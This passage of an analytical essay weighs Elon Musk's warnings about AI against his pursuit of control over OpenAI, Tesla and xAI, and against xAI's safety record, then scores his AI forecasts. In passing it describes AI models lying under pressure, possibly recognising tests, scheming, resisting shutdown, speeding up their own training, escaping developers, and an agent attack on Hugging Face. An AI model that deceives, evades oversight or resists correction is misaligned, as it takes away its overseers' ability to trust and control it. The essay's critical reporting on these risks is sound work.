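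OpenAI argues that Musk wanted a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, and left when he could not. It points out that on September 15, during the talks, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, which OpenAI was meant to become. Musk argues that he would have accepted a for-profit arm that supported the charity, but that Altman and Brockman later let the business take over and got rich from it.

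OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints notes of a call from that September beside the version in Musk's court filing. The filing quotes Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes, he is working out how to turn the non-profit into a company that could still be described that way. He says the non-profit should "still exist in some form" and that they must not lose the "moral high ground". Sutskever suggests giving the company the mission of minimizing existential risk by building friendly AGI, and Musk agrees this sounds better. Musk therefore cared, at least in conversation, about tying the company to a purpose, but the notes rule out the claim that he thought only a non-profit could safely build AGI.

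OpenAI also makes claims that no published email confirms. It says Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and felt he needed full control because not having it had hurt him before.

Musk's lawyers had damaging documents too, and the most damaging was Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them, which they never did. That is a fair point about the context, but OpenAI did create a for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left.

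In the same journal entry, Brockman recorded Zilis as saying that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI, because he was not going to give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wondered, "then why not?" This is a good question about Musk's sincerity, since he had warned the state governors about AI only that summer and knew Hassabis's argument that Mars would be no refuge from it. He may have thought that even his whole fortune would not be enough to catch Google. A person can also care about two projects at once, but it is hard to explain why the less urgent one should be funded first.

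### Tesla and Musk's departure

By OpenAI's account, Musk asked in October 2017 for two more seats on the non-profit's board, and asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for some time and not to hire people away. They never agreed. He then began to argue that OpenAI should become part of Tesla.

On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla, sent Musk an email that made the case for attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy thought that OpenAI could never match Google's spending and that publishing its research might even be helping Google for free. If OpenAI joined Tesla, he argued, its researchers could help finish self-driving software, Tesla could sell many more vehicles, and the revenue could pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". He wrote that even Tesla's chance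 of being a counterweight to Google was small, but not zero.

Musk was right that OpenAI needed much more money. But his Tesla plan would have put AGI inside a company whose shareholders expect a profit, as Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September when he considered buying a chip company through Tesla. If moving OpenAI's work into a profit-seeking business was a betrayal, the Tesla plan would have been one too.

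In his reply to Musk that day, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to put more effort into controlling AI, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions", and added that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Musk had apparently complained in private that some rivals' safety work was for show.

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on February 20, 2018. Joshua Achiam, then a young researcher there and now its chief futurist, testified that Musk gave two reasons, Local News Matters reported. The first was a conflict of interest, because Tesla was going to accelerate its AI work and recruit the same engineers. The second was that Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. He wrote that he would keep paying OpenAI's rent and support it "in spirit" (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

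Achiam told Musk in front of the staff that racing to AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety". According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam testified that the trophy came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

Achiam owns more than $50 million of OpenAI's shares, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account is not simply hostile to Musk. He said that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried" that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. If this is accurate, Musk already saw the danger of AGI as a reason to build it quickly five years before he founded xAI, and safety researchers were already warning him that speed was part of the risk.

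That December, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change, their chance of staying relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He added that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in the hands of someone whose name the published version omits. He no longer had a seat at OpenAI to bargain for, so this looks like a real and lasting fear of one person's control.

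When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it. In October 2022, Musk read that OpenAI was worth about $20 billion and told Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk shares, which he had declined, and that the offer was still open. Musk's refusal suggests that money was not his main concern.

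### Musk on the stand

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk testified the next day that AI "could kill us all". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reported that he said he had "extreme concerns" and wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not "a Terminator outcome". He raised the subject often enough that the judge stopped him after one mention. "They got it. It's enough," she said of the jury, according to SFist, which drew on the San Francisco Chronicle.

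She also barred the computer scientist Stuart Russell from using the word "extinction" when he testified about the risks of AGI because she thought it would prejudice the jury, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The jurors had to decide what OpenAI's leaders owed a donor and a charity, and fear for their own lives might have tempted them to punish the people building AI. Her ruling did not address whether AI is dangerous.

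Musk's warnings under oath add little evidence that he is sincere. He had been saying much the same since 2014, and the warnings helped his case in court, because developing AGI for profit looks worse if AGI is more dangerous.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, used the cross-examination to show that Musk had done what he was suing others for doing. He drew out the admissions about xAI's profit motive and its use of OpenAI's models, and he produced a 2018 email with a term sheet for a corporate structure through which OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion. Musk said he had not read the fine print, and Savitt pointed out that the document was four pages long. Someone who thought humanity's fate depended on OpenAI's structure had good reason to read it, though busy people do neglect attachments.

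In her closing argument, Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he really believed that AGI had to come from an open-source non-profit. He could answer that the case was about one charity and its donors, and that someone who owns a for-profit company can still object when a charity's managers sell its assets and keep the proceeds. That is a good answer for the lawsuit, but it does not reconcile xAI with his broader testimony about keeping AI away from anyone seeking a profit.

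### What Altman said about control

Altman testified on May 12 that Musk "felt very strongly" that he initially needed total control of any for-profit company. He said Musk first suggested taking 90% of the shares and then softened, though "it was always a majority". Altman recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the other founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, and Musk said something like "maybe control should just pass to my children". According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman told the court that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

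Altman had a company to protect, and Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on former colleagues' accusations that Altman had lied. His testimony is credible mainly where documents from 2017 support it. They support his account of initial control and the majority of the shares, but the 90% figure and the remark about the children depend on his and his partners' memories.

Even in Altman's version, Musk said he hadn't thought much about the succession, so nobody should treat his remark as a plan. It was still striking, because a few months later, in Paine's film, he warned about an immortal dictator, and a human dictator's death also does little to end the dictatorship if his control passes to his heirs.

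On the eleventh day of the trial, the lawyers argued over whether to correct a mistake by Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo. Molo called the dispute ironic, given what he regarded as Altman's lies. The judge cut him off and said, "This entire trial is a giant irony." She did not explain which ironies she meant. Reporters suggested some about Musk and others about OpenAI, but her remark was not a finding about either.

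### A verdict about timing

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the two- to three-year time limits for his claims. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk had wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

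The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Musk had wanted to control it, or why he sued. At most, the verdict implies that years before he sued, Musk knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of. OpenAI's supporters cannot fairly cite it as proof that he was lying about his motives, and it does not support his statement afterwards that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

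Musk promised that day to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Molo intended to ask for permission to appeal before the judge dealt with Musk's remaining claims, which she had set aside to bring the most important ones to trial quickly. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that it will consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. The appeal itself is therefore unlikely to settle what Musk wanted in 2017, even if he wins.

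### Later bids for control

Musk kept asking for control after he left OpenAI. In January 2024, when he owned about 13% of Tesla's shares, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He said he wanted enough votes to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned", and that without them he would prefer to build products elsewhere. The threat was credible because he already had xAI.

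Musk gave a more vivid reason on a call with investors in October 2025, while Tesla was asking shareholders to approve a pay package worth up to $1 trillion. He asked whether somebody could remove him after he built an enormous "robot army", and said he needed a strong influence over it, though not control. The shareholders approved the package in November, and if Tesla meets all the package's targets, he will have roughly the 25% he asked for.

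Musk may have feared that investors would hand millions of humanoid robots to someone worse than himself. But being able to remove the man in charge of a robot army is also one of the main protections against his misusing it. Musk had warned about an immortal dictator, so it was odd that he described his own possible removal only as a problem.

In February 2025 Musk, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's board refused. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped converting into a more ordinary company. Before the bid, Musk had texted Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether he was interested in "bidding up the OpenAI IP" with him and others.

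The wording of that text suggests another motive besides ownership. OpenAI's leaders were planning to pay the non-profit for giving up some of its control, and a high outside offer would make it harder for them to underpay it. If that was the purpose, the bid is weak evidence about whether Musk wanted to run OpenAI. If the bid was serious, he was trying to put one of the world's leading AI developers under the same owners as its competitor xAI.

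| Date | Organization | Control Musk sought or accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | OpenAI | One of five people to decide hard questions | He agreed, but the founders later chose a different board |
| September 2017 | A for-profit OpenAI | Most of the shares, four board seats, chief executive | The other founders refused |
| October 2017 | The non-profit OpenAI | Two more board seats | The other founders never agreed |
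| Early 2018 | OpenAI within Tesla | Leadership, as Tesla's chief executive | The other founders refused |
| January 2024 | Tesla | About 25% of the votes | Shareholders approved a path to it in November 2025 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Purchase with xAI and other investors | OpenAI's board refused |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | About 82% of the votes | He holds them |

### Fearing a dictator and wanting control

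Someone can consistently fear that a tyrant will control AI and want to control it himself if he believes he would use the power better than others would. But Hassabis and Altman could believe the same about themselves. Sutskever and Brockman did not consider Musk's good intentions enough, just as Musk did not consider Google's enough.

A better defence is that Musk could control one company without controlling AI. He told Sutskever and Brockman in 2018 that he wanted a counterweight to Google, and a world with several powerful developers has no dictator so long as they can check one another. This explains why he helped found OpenAI, turned to Tesla and might have wanted to start xAI. It also fits his public case for spreading AI widely, but not a serious attempt to buy OpenAI, because the purchase would have left fewer independent developers.

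A counterweight also doesn't need an owner whom nobody can overrule. OpenAI could have competed with Google just as hard under a board that could outvote Musk. He has also said that whoever develops superintelligence first might take over the world. If so, any counterweight might itself produce a dictator, and a company's internal rules matter most if it wins. On this view, Musk's control over xAI would be dangerous if the company achieved what he founded it to do.

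There is also a respectable safety argument for letting a worried founder keep control. Musk told the governors in 2017 that shareholders will question a company that slows down alone. A chief executive with most of the votes can delay a dangerous model and accept the losses, because investors can't dismiss him for refusing to race. This is probably the strongest reason for Musk to want control of xAI in particular. But it justifies his control only if he is willing to use it to slow down, and by Achiam's account, he wanted his independence in 2018 in order to go faster.

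The emails and testimony best fit the view that Musk sincerely feared other people controlling AI but was much less afraid of controlling it himself. The main evidence against this view is his early willingness to share power at OpenAI, but that willingness ended once it became clear that AGI would cost billions. In 2024 he offered Tesla's shareholders a sensible standard, which was that he should have influence but others should be able to overturn his decisions. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, does not meet that standard because its other shareholders cannot outvote him.

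## How xAI's conduct compares with the warnings

Musk can overrule anyone at xAI, so the company's conduct is the best evidence of how he acts on his fears when the decision is his. A developer who believed, as he says he does, that AI has a 10–20% chance of ending in catastrophe would presumably do at least five things:

1. publish a risk framework that states which test results would make the company stop;
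2. test each model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it;
3. publish the results promptly, including the bad ones;
4. employ enough safety staff, and give somebody the power to block a release;
5. delay a model when the tests give reason to.

Musk's argument for building xAI works only if the company is more careful than its rivals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers, including xAI. One common element is a set of thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new protections.

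In 2023, xAI was a new company with a weak model and could reasonably ask for some patience. It had a much weaker case by July 2025, when Musk was calling Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world.

### The risk framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Each company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The pledge resembles what Musk asked of regulators in 2017, except that each company would judge itself.

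xAI published a draft on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. In it, xAI (2025) said that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The wording exempted Grok 3, which came out a week later. The update took six months, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, and xAI released Grok 4 in the meantime, with no finished framework in force.

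The final version, dated August 20 (xAI, 2025), covered malicious use and loss of control and set one numerical condition for each. To limit misuse, it required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it was supposed to refuse. To limit loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

The MASK benchmark has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and record its answer. They then ask separately what it believes, and count the first answer as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model states consistently. Grok 4 passed, with lies on 43% of the questions.

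A limit of one half is very generous, but the choice of test is a bigger problem. MASK measures whether a model will say false things under pressure, not whether it would deceive its developers to avoid retraining or what it could do if it tried. A system clever enough to be dangerous might also recognize the test and answer honestly. AI Lab Watch, an industry watchdog, called it "crazy" to conclude from a score below one half that the risk of losing control was acceptable.

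xAI broke the rule within a week. On August 26 it published xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a report on a new coding model, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the release violated the new policy. xAI's explanation, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes, was that few people would use the model as a general assistant, so its MASK results did not "pose serious concerns". It is true that a test of honesty in conversation suits a coding tool badly. But the framework made no exception for coding tools, and a program that writes and runs software by itself is a likelier source of lost control than a chatbot.

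The current version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, contains no numerical limits. xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable", and the very short section on governance does not identify anyone with the power to block a release. The document describes some relevant work, including training against deception and trials of AI agents in closed environments. But xAI writes that loss-of-control scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and gives the example of a superintelligent system that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc.

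xAI's framework describes the danger as speculative. A speculative danger can still be probable, and the word may reflect legal caution. But the framework gives no sign that Musk, who controls xAI, has been warning about that scenario since 2014.

### Grok 4 and the missing report

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other laboratories had published theirs late, but that xAI seemed to have skipped the report entirely. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults too, but at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. Both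 men worked for competitors, though anyone could check that the report was missing.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, Fortune (2025) reported.

xAI published the results six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and they are a good reason to publish sooner. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 44–47%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI called these biological abilities its area of "highest concern". It had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low. It also pointed out, correctly, that a high score on such tests shows knowledge that could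 help build a weapon, but does not by itself mean greater risk.

The card describes the versions of Grok 4 available to customers in August, so it does not establish which filters were working on July 9. If xAI already had these results in July, it kept them from the public for six weeks. If not, it released a model with expert-level knowledge of virology before it had finished testing the model. Hendrycks's statement suggests that xAI had at least some of the results in July.

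xAI's main protection against deception was also rather thin. The company added an instruction to be honest to the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation. It reported that this sharply reduced lying, but Grok 4's poor MASK result came with the instruction in place.

### Two scandals over what Grok produced

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a system change that had told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the users it was answering. The company had altered a product with millions of users without catching a failure that users found almost immediately, and it went ahead with the launch of Grok 4 the next day. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. xAI said it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" such problems (quoted in Willison,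 2025). It fixed them quickly, but only after the public had found them.

The second scandal began around the end of December 2025, when X users had Grok remove the clothes from photographs of real people, including children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and later blocked such edits. This use of an image editor attached to a social network was easy to predict. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November 2025, describes filters against child sexual abuse material, but it covers a language model, and those filters would not help if the image editor lacked them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that teenagers could easily reach adult features because Grok did not effectively identify them. On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of real children in the state, alleging that the company ignored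 warnings from its own staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the state proves this, the main failure was the company's unwillingness to act on a risk it knew about.

### Outside grades

The most thorough outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, who had testified at the OpenAI trial, then graded nine companies in up to six areas each. They gave letter grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), judging the companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. The overall score is the average of the six areas, four of which appear here.

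| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
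| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

xAI has got worse on this measure. It received a D- in 2024, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, and a D (1.17) and fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The image scandal is an obvious explanation for the latest fall, but probably not the main one, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December. Its grades fell in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. For the first time since the index began, it also failed to return the survey.

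The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, though the company could easily have described one in the survey. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, has since sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). His complaint is one side of a dispute, but it is consistent with what the reviewers could see from outside.

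The reviewers also wrote that no procedure tied xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Rivals have a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Musk can therefore say with some justification that nobody meets the standard. However, Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, and xAI does not appear to have ever withheld a model on safety grounds.

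The index has some serious limits. It relies mainly on what companies publish, so it can't tell a company that does little from one that says little. It gives current harms the same weight as existential safety, although Musk's warnings concern the latter, where six of the nine companies failed and the best got a D+. One of the indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement against superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey, so the grades partly reward cooperation with the grader. (The institute did once take Musk's money, which makes a bias against him less likely.)

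The grades also measure how careful a company is, not how much danger it poses. Mistral scored lower than xAI, but a careless company with a weaker model may threaten humanity less than a fairly careful one with the world's most capable model.

### xAI's defence and its changes in 2026

Musk's main argument is that an AI devoted to the truth will be safer, regardless of how much paperwork its developers complete. xAI also argues that excessive caution does harm. SpaceXAI wrote that when a model refuses routine biological work, doctors and monitoring programmes become worse at detecting outbreaks, a risk it considers "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

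This argument has some merit, because models refuse harmless requests far more often than anyone tries to build a weapon with them, and a frequent small harm can add up to a large one. But helping the wrong person could, at worst, lead to an engineered pandemic that kills many millions of people, while a refused scientist can usually ask a colleague or another model. Someone who feared extinction would not normally treat wrongly refusing and wrongly helping as equally serious errors without showing the calculation.

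xAI's disclosure has clearly improved since Grok 4. It launched Grok 4.5 to the public on July 9, 2026, again without a report, as Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed five days later. In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carried the same date as the launch. xAI also publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, so outsiders can read the instructions it gives Grok. The institute's index includes none of the reports on Grok 4.5 and later models, or the June framework, because its evidence stops on June 3.

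The Grok 4.6 report is much fuller than the one for Grok 4. xAI gave outside evaluators a copy of the model without its safeguards and says they confirmed xAI's own findings about hacking. xAI also tested the safeguards against many kinds of jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model ignore its rules. In a test of hacking requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline ones, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with 22.8% to 35.7%. Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless requests.

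xAI designed that test itself, however. It is an earlier version of HackerBench, the source of one of the records that Deutscher reported for Grok 4.7. A company can easily do well on its own exam, even without meaning to cheat, because it trains its model with the same dangers in mind.

Grok 4.6 had a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. However, xAI had changed the scoring so that a model playing an obvious role no longer counted as lying. The correction is sensible, but it means readers can't tell from the two figures how much more honest Grok became.

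xAI reports that Grok 4.6 falls below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, but the published framework gives no figures for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert score that xAI had given a year earlier. If xAI has a threshold for that test, it is above 67.4%, and the public can't judge whether it is reasonable.

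### Which failures bear on extinction

The sexualised images gravely harmed the people in them, but they are weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Grok did what its users asked. Preventing such images is a different problem from controlling a superintelligence, and a company could be very careful about either one and still fail at the other.

The antisemitic posts are closer to what Musk fears. xAI asked Grok to be blunt and did not want it to praise Hitler, but it did. This was a small version of Musk's hedge fund story, without the danger to humanity. Given his beliefs, Musk should have concluded that even a model's maker cannot predict how it will follow a simple instruction, and that developers should therefore test changes before releasing them.

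The technical reports contain more serious evidence, but they attracted much less attention. Under "behaviors", the Grok 4.6 report covers only honesty under pressure and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. It contains no test of whether the model would sabotage work, resist being shut down or hide its actions from its overseers. Such tests exist, though they are imperfect. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with good tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals.

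xAI also treats AI that improves AI mainly as a selling point. The reviewers had criticized the company for publishing no data on this ability, which could let progress outrun human control. It now publishes some, under the heading "R&D enablement". In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven, of which xAI put three into use. They raised the speed of different stages of its work by 1.5% and 3.1%.

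Those gains are small, and engineers at every leading laboratory use AI this way. But SpaceXAI writes that models able to contribute to their own training will reinforce "the model-training loop", which is the kind of acceleration Musk warned about in 2015. The company presents this as progress and sets no level of ability at which it would stop to check that people were still in control. xAI now measures how far its models can speed up their own development, and it could set a limit without waiting for regulators or rivals to act.

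## How his AI forecasts have turned out

How long xAI has to set such a limit depends on how fast AI is advancing, which Musk has been trying to predict since 2014. After interviewing him in July, The Economist wrote that he sees himself as a modern Cassandra, better than most people at predicting the future but doomed to be disbelieved.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if it has a deadline and a test that people who disagree about it would both accept. Musk usually gives a deadline, which is to his credit, but he rarely gives a test. For example, he says AI will be "smarter" than people without saying at what.

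In the table below, a forecast is "met" if it came true by its deadline, "early" if it missed its deadline but had largely come true by December 2026, and "missed" if it had not largely come true by then. It is "untestable" if nobody could say what would count as success, and "open" if its deadline has not yet passed.

What AI can do in December 2026 sets a high standard for judging these forecasts. AI has proved famous open theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859, and AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lists of AI's weaknesses from 2022 or 2024 no longer show what it can do, but are still useful for judging a forecast that fell due in 2025. The table leaves out Musk's 10–20% odds of catastrophe because no outcome has tested them yet.

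### What he forecast

Musk's earliest dated forecast was a comment on the website Edge in 2014. The comment soon disappeared, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted part of it, and a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserved more. He wrote that only people with direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast AI was moving. He added that the leading companies believed they could keep bad superintelligences "from escaping into the Internet".

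The Independent reported that Musk gave a date in 2020 for AI overtaking people, and said that very smart people overlook AI because they can't imagine a computer as smart as they are. In 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would probably arrive by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). He made two more forecasts in 2023, one in the week he announced xAI and the other at the New York Times's DealBook Summit that November.

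Musk made his best-known AI forecast in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would soon be smarter than any one person. Fortune (2024) noted that his forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* includes Musk's full answer, which also compares AI with all humans combined. Mind Matters quoted a stronger claim that Musk made in Riyadh in October 2024.

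| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, "10 years at most" | 2024 | Untestable | *Musk on AGI Timeframes* |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Early | The Independent |
| May 2022 | AGI, most likely by 2029 | End of 2029 | Open | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | July 2029 | Open | Talk on Twitter |
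| November 2023 | AI that can write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's or discover new physics, in under three years | November 2026 | Met, on a generous reading | DealBook Summit |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Early | Fortune |
| April 2024 | AI's "sentient compute" probably exceeds all humans "in 5 years" | April 2029 | Untestable | Marcus |
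| October 2024 | AI does "anything that any human can do, possibly within the next year or two" | October 2026 | Missed | Mind Matters |
| October 2025 | Chance that Grok 5 achieves AGI "now at 10% and rising" | Release of Grok 5 | Open | TeslaMagz |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 comes out in the first quarter of 2026 | March 2026 | Missed | 新智元 |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence in about five years | July 2031 | Untestable | The Economist |
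| August 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open | Free Press Journal |
| September 2026 | AI surpasses people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | End of 2028 | Open | Jin |
| November 2026 | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | None | Untestable | srmanuel |

Musk's 2014 comment can't be tested because he never said what would count as "seriously dangerous." If he mainly meant AI getting out onto the internet and doing damage, the nearest match is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which came to light in July 2026. On that reading, his prediction was early by less than two years.

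Whether Musk's April 2024 forecast came true depends on what "smarter than any one human" means. Marcus took it to mean that AI could do any intellectual work that any person can do, so a single counterexample would refute the forecast. On this reading, the forecast failed at the end of 2025 and has still not come true. Musk seems to agree, since he now expects AI to become superhuman at all digital work only at the end of 2027. On a looser reading, AI only has to beat any single person across a wide range of hard questions, which was largely true by December 2026.

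The forecast was early partly because Musk overestimated how fast computing power was growing. He told Tangen that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months. Epoch AI's estimates are closer to two- or threefold a year. Over the 21 months to the end of 2025, tenfold annual growth would have multiplied the hardware by about 56, and threefold growth by about 7.

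In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would surpass all humans combined in five years, and in July 2026 he still put this about five years away. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had also quietly moved the date for AI beating individual people from 2025 to 2027. That is slightly unfair, because the newer forecast is more precise. It covers only work that doesn't involve "shaping atoms", so one digital task that people still do better in January 2028 would refute it. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the jobs the forecast covers.

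These moving dates also undermine the test Musk proposed at Stanford in 2015, that progress is accelerating if the expected dates get earlier every year. His own dates for AI got later between 2024 and 2026, even though AI was improving very quickly, because his first guesses had been too early.

Three weeks after the forecast about digital work, Musk made a broader one. The AI researcher François Chollet had reposted his 2021 prediction that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* [AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027], reported that Musk replied that this was too conservative. But Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, pointed out that a science can depend on computers without AI surpassing people at it.

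### Grok 5 and AGI

In September 2025 Musk wrote that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5", and that he had never thought so before, The Independent reported. By October 18 he put the chance at 10%. He also wrote that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", according to TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has a 10% chance of achieving AGI*.

A 10% forecast is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If Grok 5 falls short of AGI, Musk's 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01, which is excellent. His statement that it *will* be AGI, taken as 100%, scores 1, the worst possible. The phrase "indistinguishable from AGI" doesn't reconcile the two, because a system that nobody could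 tell from AGI would pass any test for it. The two statements come close to contradicting each other, probably through carelessness.

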